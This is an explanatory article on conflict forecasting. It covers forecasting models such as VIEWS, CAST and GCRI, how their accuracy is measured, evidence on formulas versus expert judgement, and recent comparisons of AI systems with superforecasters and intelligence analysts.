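# Human judgement and forecasting models in conflict prevention and intelligence

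## What conflict forecasts are and how they are made

Conflict forecasting uses statistical and AI models to estimate where and when organised violence will break out or get worse, and how many people it will kill. Foreign ministries, defence departments, UN agencies and intelligence services read these estimates alongside reports from their own staff. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, describe how forecasting grew from a rarity into an established field over the past decade and a half. They attribute this growth to better data, cheaper computing and a worry among conflict researchers that scholars were basing policy advice on theories whose predictive power nobody had checked.

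Armed conflict killed about 244,600 people in 2025, the highest toll since 1994, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project that counts such deaths (Bartlett, *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, 2026). Governments spend modest sums on forecasting conflict. British funding for the Complex Risk Analytics Fund (CRAF'd), a UN fund for crisis data, is £6.24 million, according to a ministerial answer of 27 October 2026 (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). CRAF'd granted $700,000 to extend VIEWS, a forecasting system described below, according to *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual report by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

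People disagree about how much of an intelligence analyst's work such models can take over. Some would let the model make the forecast and stop analysts from changing it. Others think forecasts are a small part of what an analyst produces, and still others would divide the work between analysts and models.

### Forecast, warning, assessment

A conflict forecast gives a probability, or a range of outcomes, for a stated event, place and period. Suppose an invented country, Kessara, has had nine years of peace and will hold an election in September, and the governor of its northern province keeps a private militia. In January, a model estimates a 6 percent probability that fighting in Kessara will kill at least 25 people by the end of December. Anyone can check such forecasts afterwards, but only by comparing many of them with what happened, because a 6 percent probability is compatible with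 both a peaceful year and a violent one.

In the last week of August, a desk officer in a European foreign ministry writes to the minister that the governor's men have blocked the airport road, that the electoral commission will announce the result on 3 September, and that mediators who want to be in the capital by then have to fly this week. This is a warning, a message to someone able to act that a danger is near enough to need a decision. A warning has an addressee and a deadline, but it need not contain a number.

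An assessment is the intelligence analyst's full product and takes longer to write than a forecast. It covers what is happening, why, what may follow and how sure the analyst is. An assessment of Kessara might include one line on the 6 percent forecast and run to eight pages on the governor's quarrel with the president, the source of the militia's pay, whether the army would fire on the militia, and which of these judgements rest on a single informant.

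People in the field use these terms more loosely. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), an organisation that records political violence around the world, separates "warning" from "prediction" by horizon, or how far ahead each looks. ACLED's *The Raleigh Report* (2025) uses "warning" for short-term patterns supported by evidence and "prediction" for anything from one to thirty years ahead. By the definitions used here, ACLED's short-term numbers are also forecasts, and they become a warning when somebody presents them to a person who can act. An early warning system is the data, models, people and procedures that an organisation uses to spot coming conflict.

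### Counting past violence

A conflict forecasting model needs a record of past conflict. Coders compile this record mostly from news reports, entering the date, place, participants and deaths for each violent event. UCDP counts deaths caused when an organised group uses armed force against another organised group or civilians, and it publishes provisional figures monthly with a lag of at most a month. ACLED covers a wider range of events. It records battles regardless of the number of deaths, as well as protests and riots.

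The choice between UCDP and ACLED data can change where violence appears on a map. Mittermaier and Gottwick compared the two for Nigeria in 2020 and found that ACLED captured far more violence in the centre and north-east, where farmers and herders clash on a small scale. UCDP includes a group only if it is organised to some degree and its violence reaches a minimum level, and these clashes often meet neither condition. A model trained on UCDP data therefore forecasts something somewhat different from one trained on ACLED data, even when both are said to forecast conflict.

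The modeller then adds up the events by place and period. The places are usually whole countries, which suit the way ministries organise their desks, or cells on a grid that ignores borders. The cells usually measure half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, about 55 by 55 kilometres at the equator. Most entries in the resulting table are zeros, which cause much of the difficulty in measuring accuracy. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of zeros as 87 percent when each entry covers one country in one month, and 99 percent when it covers one grid cell in one month.

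### Adding predictors and training the model

Next, the modeller gathers the predictors, which are facts known at the time of forecasting that might affect what happens later, such as income, population, type of government, terrain, rainfall and, most importantly, earlier violence. Combining these into one consistent table is often most of the work. The modeller also chooses the target, which is either a yes-or-no event (whether anyone will die in fighting in a given place) or a quantity (how many people will die).

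*Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) describes the data that go into one such model. For each country and month, the model uses the number of months since the last battle death and the number of battle deaths per head over the past six months, one year, five years and ten years. It also uses the share of a country's news coverage devoted to each of 15 topics, which an algorithm identifies from more than five million newspaper articles by finding words that tend to occur together. Older coverage gets less weight, with last month's news counting 80 percent as much as this month's and news from the month before that counting 64 percent as much.

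The table then goes into a random forest, which builds many decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions, such as whether anyone has died in fighting in the past six months and, if nobody has, whether conflict takes up an unusual share of the news. Each branch ends in an estimate of risk. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in the data, so the method builds each tree on a random part of the table and combines the trees' estimates.

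Conflict forecasts depend mostly on earlier violence. Mittermaier and Gottwick examined this with a model of communal violence (fighting between groups organised around a shared identity) in West Africa, trained on data from 2012–2019 and tested on 2020. When they left out the history of conflict, data on climate and farming improved the forecasts, and so did data on government and trust in local leaders. Once they put the history back, neither set of data made any real difference, and different versions of the model often varied less than repeated runs of the same version. They attribute this to past fighting already reflecting the effects of drought or bad government. The test covered only one region and one year, but Mueller and colleagues also find that past violence is an excellent predictor of further violence. It helps least in places that have had none, and models do poorly at predicting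 new wars.

### Testing on years the model has not seen

A model can fit past data perfectly and still forecast badly, so developers hold back the most recent data, train the model on the rest and compare its forecasts with what happened. Mueller and colleagues do this on a rolling basis. They train on data from 1989–2009, forecast from January 2010, then add a month of data, retrain and forecast again, repeating the process up to 2023. At each step the model uses only information that a decision-maker could have had on that date. For forecasts of the next 12 months, the newest case available for training is always a year old, because the outcomes of later cases are not yet known.

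This is a reasonable approximation of forecasting, but only the forecasts published since the project's website opened in July 2021 were about a future that was still unknown. The team also chose the model's settings based on their performance in the early 2010s. Those years count towards the published scores, so the scores may make the model look slightly better than it is.

The other safeguard is to compare a model's forecasts with simple baselines, such as predicting zero deaths everywhere or repeating the latest observed figure. These baselines are harder to beat than they look. Hegre and colleagues recall that in an earlier competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, a model that always predicted "no change" outscored most of the entries on common measures.

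### Four systems in use

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is a joint project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, the system forecasts monthly deaths in state-based conflict (fighting in which at least one side is a government) from one to 36 months ahead, and the probability that deaths will exceed set thresholds. It covers countries worldwide and grid cells in Africa and the Middle East. PRIO lists the British, German and Canadian governments among its users. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is building VIEWS forecasts into a scheme to release money before food crises, but the scheme had not started by February 2026. PRIO rarely learns what governments do with the forecasts because of political sensitivities.

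Mueller and colleagues, economists in Barcelona and Cambridge, produce Conflictforecast.org. For more than 170 countries, it gives the probability of any death in battle and the probability of armed conflict (at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month) over the next three and the next twelve months. It also gives the expected intensity of violence in each country. For about 65,000 grid cells, it gives the probability of any violence over the next 12 months. It does not try to predict one state's invasion of another. The forecasts are free to download, and the team offers them to researchers and people who work in conflict prevention.

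ACLED released its Conflict Alert System, CAST, in March 2023, according to its *CAST endpoint*. CAST forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in every country and province for each of the next six four-week periods. ACLED updates the forecasts weekly, according to its *CAST methodology*. Because CAST forecasts events rather than deaths, as VIEWS does, the two can disagree about a province without either being wrong. Planners and analysts who accept ACLED's terms can use it through a dashboard or a data feed.

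The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs the EU's model, the Global Conflict Risk Index (GCRI). The Centre's *About GCRI* describes scores for 140 countries, calculated by multiplying the probability of violent conflict over the next four years by its likely intensity. A country with a 10 percent chance of a war of intensity 6 thus gets the same score, 0.6, as one with a 30 percent chance of a war of intensity 2. According to the EU's institute for security studies (EUISS), the EU's annual early warning cycle starts with the GCRI ranking, and the EU's diplomatic service and the Commission then add the knowledge of country experts. The Joint Research Centre (2022) was also piloting a separate model for Africa that forecast conflict one to six months ahead for areas within countries.

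### Measuring accuracy

The share of correct predictions is a nearly worthless measure of conflict forecasts. A forecast of "no deaths" for every grid cell in every month would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every case in which people died. Forecasters use other measures, and one invented example can illustrate most of them.

Suppose 200 provinces are at peace in January and eight of them see conflict by December. The base rate, which is how often an event happens across comparable cases, is 8 in 200, or 4 percent. A model ranks all 200 provinces by risk, and a ministry flags the top 20. Four of these see conflict. The other 16 stay at peace, so they are false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged cases in which conflict follows, is 4 in 20, or 20 percent. Recall, the share of all conflicts that were flagged, is 4 in 8, or 50 percent. The ministry could catch more of the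 eight conflicts by flagging more provinces, but it would also raise more false alarms.

Real base rates vary widely with the event and the comparison. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on a new forecasting method, reports that 77 countries, or 40 percent, had at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025. For a country that has had five years without armed conflict, Mueller and colleagues estimate that the chance of it within twelve months is only a few percent. Kessara fits this second comparison, so its 6 percent now looks only slightly worse than normal.

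The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks cases by risk. The curve plots the share of conflicts correctly flagged against the share of peaceful cases wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging falls. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen case of conflict ranks above a randomly chosen case of peace. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the eight provinces where conflict occurred ranked 3rd, 8th, 12th, 19th, 24th, 31st, 40th and 55th in the model's list, and the other 192 provinces stayed peaceful. There are 8 × 192 = 1,536 pairs of one conflict province and one peaceful province. The peaceful province ranks higher in 156 of these pairs, so the AUC is 1 − 156/1,536, or about 0.90.

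So a model with an AUC of 0.90, which most people would call very good, is wrong about four out of five of the provinces it flags. The ROC curve plots false alarms as a share of all peaceful provinces, and 16 out of 192 is only 8 percent. Precision is the share of flagged provinces where conflict occurs, which here is four out of 20. When peace is far more common than conflict, a small fraction of the peaceful provinces easily outnumbers a large fraction of the violent ones.

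A high AUC doesn't guarantee high precision. For armed conflict within a year in countries that had been free of it for five years, the best model of Mueller and colleagues has an AUC of about 0.85. Its precision is around 20 percent at a recall of 20 percent, which means that about four in five flags are false and four in five conflicts go unflagged. When they include countries with recent fighting, the AUC rises to between 0.92 and 0.93, and precision stays above 80 percent when the model flags half the outbreaks. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), which forecasts from past patterns of violence alone, reports an AUC of 0.93 but an average precision (precision averaged over all possible thresholds for raising a flag) of 0.27. Mueller and colleagues' model has an average precision of 0.71 at almost the same AUC.

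Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model gives 50 provinces a 10 percent chance of conflict each, about five should see it. If 15 do, the model's probabilities are too low, and if only one does, they are probably too high. Halving every probability in a well-calibrated forecast leaves the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged, but makes the forecast badly calibrated. A forecaster who gives all 200 provinces the base rate of 4 percent is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose among them. A ministry needs only good ranking to decide which ten countries to discuss first, but it also needs good calibration to weigh the downsides of acting against the chance of war.

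### Why newer systems publish a range

Until recently, most systems produced a single number for each place, such as an expected death toll. For a country like Kessara, where peace is by far the most likely outcome, that number is close to zero, and readers can't tell from it that there is a small chance of catastrophe. Two forecasts can also have the same average but describe very different risks. If a province has a 99 percent chance of no deaths and a 1 percent chance of 600, its expected death toll is six. A second province with an even chance of four or eight deaths has the same expected toll. The first province will probably be quiet but has a small chance of war, while the second has a steady, low-level problem for the police.

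A single number can also mislead when a war is already in progress. PRIO's central estimate for Ukraine in 2026 was 28,300 battle deaths. When the forecast came out, about 59,600 had already been recorded for 2025. The model allows for the war ending during the year, and an average across futures where it ends and futures where it continues may not be close to the death toll in either case.

Officials tend to ask how likely it is that deaths will pass a threshold such as 1,000. A model can answer this if it gives probabilities across the full range of possible death tolls. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) summarises an EU workshop where speakers made this case and added that an unforeseen escalation does far more harm than an unforeseen calm.

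Forecasters produce ranges in different ways. In the VIEWS challenge, where 13 teams competed to forecast deaths with a measure of uncertainty, each team supplied a large sample of possible death tolls for every place and month, with likelier tolls appearing more often. ACLED reruns CAST on earlier periods, stores the errors for each place and forecast horizon, and adds the spread of those errors to the new forecast. If CAST forecasts 40 events in a province, and 95 percent of the time the actual number there was between 15 below and 25 above the forecast, the range runs from 25 to 65.

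Scoring a range takes more than checking whether the truth fell inside it, because an absurdly wide one would always pass. Hegre and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, in which lower is better:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to a toll of x or fewer, y is the actual toll, and 1{x ≥ y} is 0 when x is below the actual toll and 1 otherwise. The score rises as the forecast places more probability far from the actual toll, so lower is better. In their example, a confident forecast gives 90 percent to no deaths and 10 percent to 101, and a cautious one gives 50 percent to no deaths and 50 percent to 120. If nobody dies, the confident forecast scores 1.01 and the cautious one 30. If 101 people die, the confident forecast scores 81.81 and the cautious one 30. Over one case of each kind, the cautious forecast does better,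 averaging 30 against 41.41. But the confident forecast does better when its probabilities match how often the deaths occur. If 101 people died in only one case in ten, as it implied, it would average about 9, and the cautious one would still average 30.

A range built from past errors can be no wider than the largest errors on record. A province that has been quiet since records began will get a narrow range close to zero, even if its governor is planning violence.

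## The case for letting models make the forecast

Some people think a ministry should take its probability of war from a model and pass that number to the minister unchanged. An analyst could still explain the number or write at length about local details, such as a governor's militia, but could not raise it from 6 percent to 25 percent because the situation felt worse. This view depends on claims about consistency, coverage, scoring and, most of all, accuracy.

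A finished statistical model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data. Two analysts with the same file on Kessara may disagree, and one analyst may judge it differently after a bad week. Language models are AI systems, trained on text, that can read reports, reason in words and state probabilities. Unlike a finished statistical model, a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so developers ask it several times and combine the answers. Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast public events, has its standard bots forecast each question five times.

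Six analysts in an early warning unit can't write a new forecast for every province in the world each month, so they watch the places they already worry about. A model can cover every province. ACLED's system, CAST, forecast two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023 for Ceará, a Brazilian state where criminal factions had been fighting. All three forecasts were correct, according to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). One correct set of forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy, but few foreign ministries would have had anyone watching Ceará.

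Anyone can also score a numerical forecast against the outcome. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that wrote it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent, though they had all agreed to the wording. Nobody can tell afterwards whether such an estimate was right, so its writers can't learn much from the outcome.

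All of this matters only if the models forecast well. The argument that they forecast at least as well as experts began in clinical psychology.

### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared predictions made by professionals with predictions made by formulas. They covered whether students would do well in training, whether prisoners would reoffend and whether patients would recover from psychosis, among other outcomes. The professionals weighed up the information about each person, while the formulas combined a few facts using fixed weights. The formula did about as well as the professional or better in all but one of the studies.

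Later reviews had far more evidence. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average than professionals. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and professionals did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. The gap remained even when the professionals were experienced. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners and found a 13 percent advantage for formulas in the most rigorous studies.

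In a large share of the studies, formulas and experts performed about equally well. These figures are often quoted as if formulas always win, but the safer conclusion is that expert judgement rarely does better. That still favours formulas, since they cost almost nothing to run.

Part of the explanation is the consistency described above. Lewis Goldberg showed this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), using 29 clinicians who had judged from personality test scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a simple formula that imitated the clinician's judgements. The formula used no information that the clinician lacked, but it usually diagnosed the patients more accurately because it applied the clinician's own way of weighing the scores consistently.

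Grove and colleagues also found that professionals did relatively worse when the information included an interview. A vivid impression of a person seems to distract the judge from duller facts that predict better. Something similar could happen to an analyst who has just met the governor of Kessara's northern province and found him charming.

Clinical psychology differs from conflict forecasting in ways that should limit how far its findings are applied. A parole board can fit a formula to data on thousands of prisoners and find out within a few years who reoffended. Few countries fall into war after nine years of peace, and each does so in its own way. A formula fitted to so few cases may predict little better than the base rate.

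### Political experts and the tournaments

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about the basic course of the cold war (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). To test political experts, he recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected about 28,000 forecasts from them over nearly two decades. Typically, an expert divided 100 percent probability among three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. After waiting to see what happened, Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

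The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave each outcome the same probability. Crude rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue, did better than the experts, and statistical models did better still. Specialists were hardly better in their own field than well-read outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

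Tetlock's study is much closer to conflict forecasting than the parole studies are, and its crude rules resemble the baselines that conflict models have to beat. But many of his questions were about events several years ahead, which nobody forecasts well. His experts also had little reason to improve, since nobody outside the study was scoring them.

In 2011 the US intelligence services' research agency, IARPA, started a four-year forecasting tournament. Five research teams gave daily probabilities on about 500 questions in all, such as whether a clash in the East or South China Sea would kill anyone by a certain date. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78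 percent in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

The project gave some volunteers about an hour's training in probability, put some in teams and scored them all. At the end of each year it named the top 2 percent superforecasters and had them work together. If they had only been lucky, most would have fallen back to the average the next year, but about 70 percent stayed in the top group.

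An algorithm produced the team's entry. It averaged the volunteers' probabilities, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the average further from 50 percent. That last step makes sense if forecasters hold different evidence. If ten people each say 70 percent for different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would probably give a higher probability, perhaps 85 percent.

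The tournament is mixed evidence for replacing judgement with models. With practice and feedback, ordinary people became far better at forecasting than the record of Tetlock's earlier experts would suggest. Yet the best forecasts came from a formula that nobody on the team could adjust by hand, which is close to what advocates of models recommend. People still supplied the formula's inputs, but language models have since made it possible to generate those without people.

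### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions about events that have not yet happened. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices and ACLED's counts of political violence.

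Scores run up to 100 and depend on the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions and adjusted for their difficulty:

Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier)

A forecaster who always says 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. One who gives 70 percent to every event that happens and 30 percent to every event that doesn't has a Brier score of 0.09 and an index of 70.

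In the first comparison, in 2024, superforecasters did best and even the general public beat every language model. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had overtaken the public but still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

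The best AI systems appear to have matched the superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. By the autumn, Harford was reporting scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special preparation scored just over 61.

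The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench comes from 39 people who forecast once, on 21 July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. The AI systems have since answered other questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a two-year-old snapshot of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also accepts that the comparison gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

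Metaculus avoids this difficulty by giving bots and people the same questions at the same time. For its spring 2026 test, Metaculus picked ten of the best bots using one set of questions, then compared them with ten professional forecasters on another 99. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said. For each team, Metaculus combined the ten forecasts into one. If an event happened, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question was

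100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the bots gave a lower probability than the professionals did to what happened. The table shows the average score for each season of the test so far. The last column converts that average into the probability the bots would have given the right answer on a typical question where the professionals gave it 60 percent.

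| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability where professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest figure for the gap between professionals and bots. The gap is small and could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had a clearer advantage as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, though nine had done so in spring.

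A third test, the Metaculus Cup, is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from a company called Preseen came third. On 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He changed his mind partly because the bots do much more research. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. He also came to think that judgement matters less than he once believed, because people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do.

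By the end of 2026, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are about level on questions of this kind. This is less certain for geopolitics, because the Metaculus questions also included topics such as how many cars Tesla would deliver and how warm March would be. In spring the bots did better than the professionals on questions with a numerical answer but worse on yes-or-no questions, the form most questions about war take. Metaculus warns that the samples are too small to rely on. After talking to people in the field, Alexander guessed in July, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better in everything else.

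Alexander also quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. In the 2026 results, models matched trained people but did not clearly outperform them, which is consistent with the prediction.

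Models would only need to match human forecasters to be worth using, because they cost far less. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes. At that price, a ministry could ask one question about each of 190 countries for about $1,500 a month. Hiring superforecasters for a single question costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. But the ministry would need to choose its system carefully. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots from the summer test, instead of the best ten, the combined forecast scored −12.08 against the professionals.

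### How much the machines borrow from the crowd

Half of the ForecastBench questions show forecasters a recent prediction market price or a similar crowd forecast. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 36 percent. The institute regards these market questions as the better test of human-like skill, because many concern one-off events that call for judgement. It emphasised that Cassi's system had overtaken the superforecasters on them.

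Dominus calculated that a forecaster who simply copied the market price would score 70.9. As of August 2026, the superforecasters scored 75.6 on market questions and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of the 527 entries with enough settled questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none did significantly better, and only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

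ForecastBench also tests some ordinary language models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with the price, which is less than they would have scored by copying it, and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50 percent every time.

This matters for conflict because nobody runs a market on most of the places an early warning system has to cover. Kessara's northern province would have no price, and perhaps Kessara wouldn't either. An AI forecaster that does well by adjusting a crowd's estimate might do much worse where there is no crowd. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so the results don't show that they would do any better without them. The models in the paired test had none of the search tools and other components that specialised systems use, so Cassi's system might lose much less accuracy without a price.

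The other half of the test gives more support to letting models make the forecast. Its questions are generated from data series, including counts of violent events, and carry no market price. In July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in the institute's preliminary results. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment says these questions give AI its largest advantage because they reward looking up long records and working out base rates. That is true, but much of conflict forecasting consists of the same work. These results don't show how language models do on conflict data alone.

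### RAND's forecast for Iran

In February 2026, RAND, an American think-tank that does much of its work for the US government, completed an AI forecasting system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting. The name also refers to a planning method that RAND developed with Metaculus. Experts using the method write scenarios and pick out signs that would show each one coming true. They turn those signs into questions with checkable answers, and forecasters assign probabilities to the answers. As answers come in, the experts revise the scenarios.

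In May, during an uneasy truce between the United States and Iran, The Economist asked RAND to try the system on Iran. The system gave a 20 percent chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. The magazine said many experts would give a lower figure. The system had no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted its inputs or outputs, although people normally do so when a government agency commissions a forecast. Anthony Vassalo, a former senior US intelligence official who heads RAND's work on prediction technology, called the system "the better crystal ball" that policymakers had long wanted.

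The forecast shows how quickly a system can now put a number on a question that experts find very hard. It is weak evidence of accuracy, because one outcome can't show whether 20 percent was right. It was also close to what the crowd already thought. On 4 May the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of the regime falling before 2027 at 19 percent, according to Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?*. An official could have looked up that price for free and learned almost the same thing. The two questions were worded slightly differently, and the similar numbers don't prove that RAND's system used the market.

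RAND has closed its crowd forecasting programme. It launched the RAND Forecasting Initiative in September 2024, taking over a platform that two American universities had run. In May 2025 it still wanted the initiative to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The platform is now a read-only archive, with no reason given for the closure. Over seven seasons, including those under earlier owners, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts there, and 298 of its 409 questions were scored.

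Some of RAND's own analysts don't go as far as the position described here. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to analysts' established methods, not a replacement for them.

### Questions that are easy to settle

Every test described so far uses questions that someone can settle beyond dispute by a fixed date, but officials often want to know things that can't be settled that way. A minister may ask whether the governor of Kessara's northern province is preparing to break with the president. To turn that into a test question, someone has to replace it with a question about an event, such as whether the governor's men will fight the army before 31 December. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends that governments set up a formal process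 for this translation, including a review of whether each question is still relevant to policy. Until AI systems do this reliably, people have to choose the questions, and a forecaster can score very well on questions that don't address what officials need to know.

Many test questions also have nearly certain answers when they are asked. Dominus found that half of the market questions on ForecastBench had prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent. A ministry can usefully learn from these whether a forecaster makes foolish mistakes, but it learns little about how the forecaster handles doubtful cases. Longer-range questions take years to resolve, so short-range ones dominate the scores at first.

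Questions about what would happen if a government acted are even harder. A foreign minister deciding whether to send mediators wants the probability of fighting with them and without them. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since but were still behind superforecasters. Even a good answer may mislead, because governments send mediators to places where war is already likely, so fighting may be more common where mediators go even if they only help.

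Supporters can accept most of this. The same filter applied to Tetlock's experts and to the superforecasters, so it doesn't bias the comparison between people and machines on the questions that remain. Supporters also want to hand over only the probabilities of defined events. The objection does count against treating a high ForecastBench score as evidence that a machine understands Kessara.

### Answers leaking from the past

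Fighting broke out between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces on 15 April 2023. A language model trained on text from 2025 has processed thousands of articles about it. If a researcher asks that model to estimate the chance of fighting in Khartoum as if it were March 2023, a high estimate isn't evidence that the model can forecast. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't reliably help, and a search tool can also reveal the outcome, for instance through an old web page that somebody has since updated.

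For this reason, the results above come from live tests, in which nobody knew the answer when the forecasters gave their probabilities. Betting with real money is equally safe from leaks. Alexander met one founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. But people whose bots lost money are less likely to mention it at a conference, so these stories are much weaker evidence than a tournament that publishes every entrant's score.

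Live tests collect evidence slowly. The spring Metaculus comparison had 99 questions on all subjects. A test of whether AI can foresee wars in peaceful countries would need to run for years before enough wars had started to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. Researchers can more safely test an older statistical model on decades of past data, because it uses only the numbers in its table.

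### Secret information and the accuracy of analysts

Intelligence analysts read intercepted calls, agents' reports and satellite images that AI and volunteer forecasters never see. If this secret information makes forecasts more accurate, an AI system could equal the superforecasters and still do worse than the analysts it would replace. Two sets of evidence address whether the information helps, and they support different conclusions.

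During the IARPA forecasting tournament, US intelligence staff with security clearances traded on an internal prediction market that covered many of the same questions. In 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the tournament's best forecasters had done about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts with access to secret data. Many people have repeated the figure since. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review by a group that wants to reform American foreign policy-making, also says that new forecasting methods have outperformed highly trained analysts.

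The comparison is less damaging to analysts than it sounds. In *Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin point out that it was between the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm for combining forecasts and the intelligence staff's prediction market, which had little trading. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the intelligence staff. Much of the gap may therefore come from the method of combining forecasts. Even so, the intelligence staff had secret information that the volunteers lacked, and it doesn't seem to have made their forecasts much more accurate on these questions.

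The internal market may itself have been more accurate than the reports analysts normally write. In *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports and a Prediction Market*, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) had analysts read intelligence reports and estimate the probability each report implied for questions on the market. The market was more accurate than these estimates. David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, replied that it was too soon to conclude that the market was better than the reports, because the probabilities came from readers and the reports' writers might have given different ones.

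Mandel had stronger evidence in the analysts' favour. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Alan Barnes checked the outcomes of 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian government intelligence unit, whose analysts had given them numerical probabilities. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and their probabilities were very well calibrated. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. Few of the analysts' forecasts fell between 40 and 60 percent, so they weren't avoiding firm predictions.

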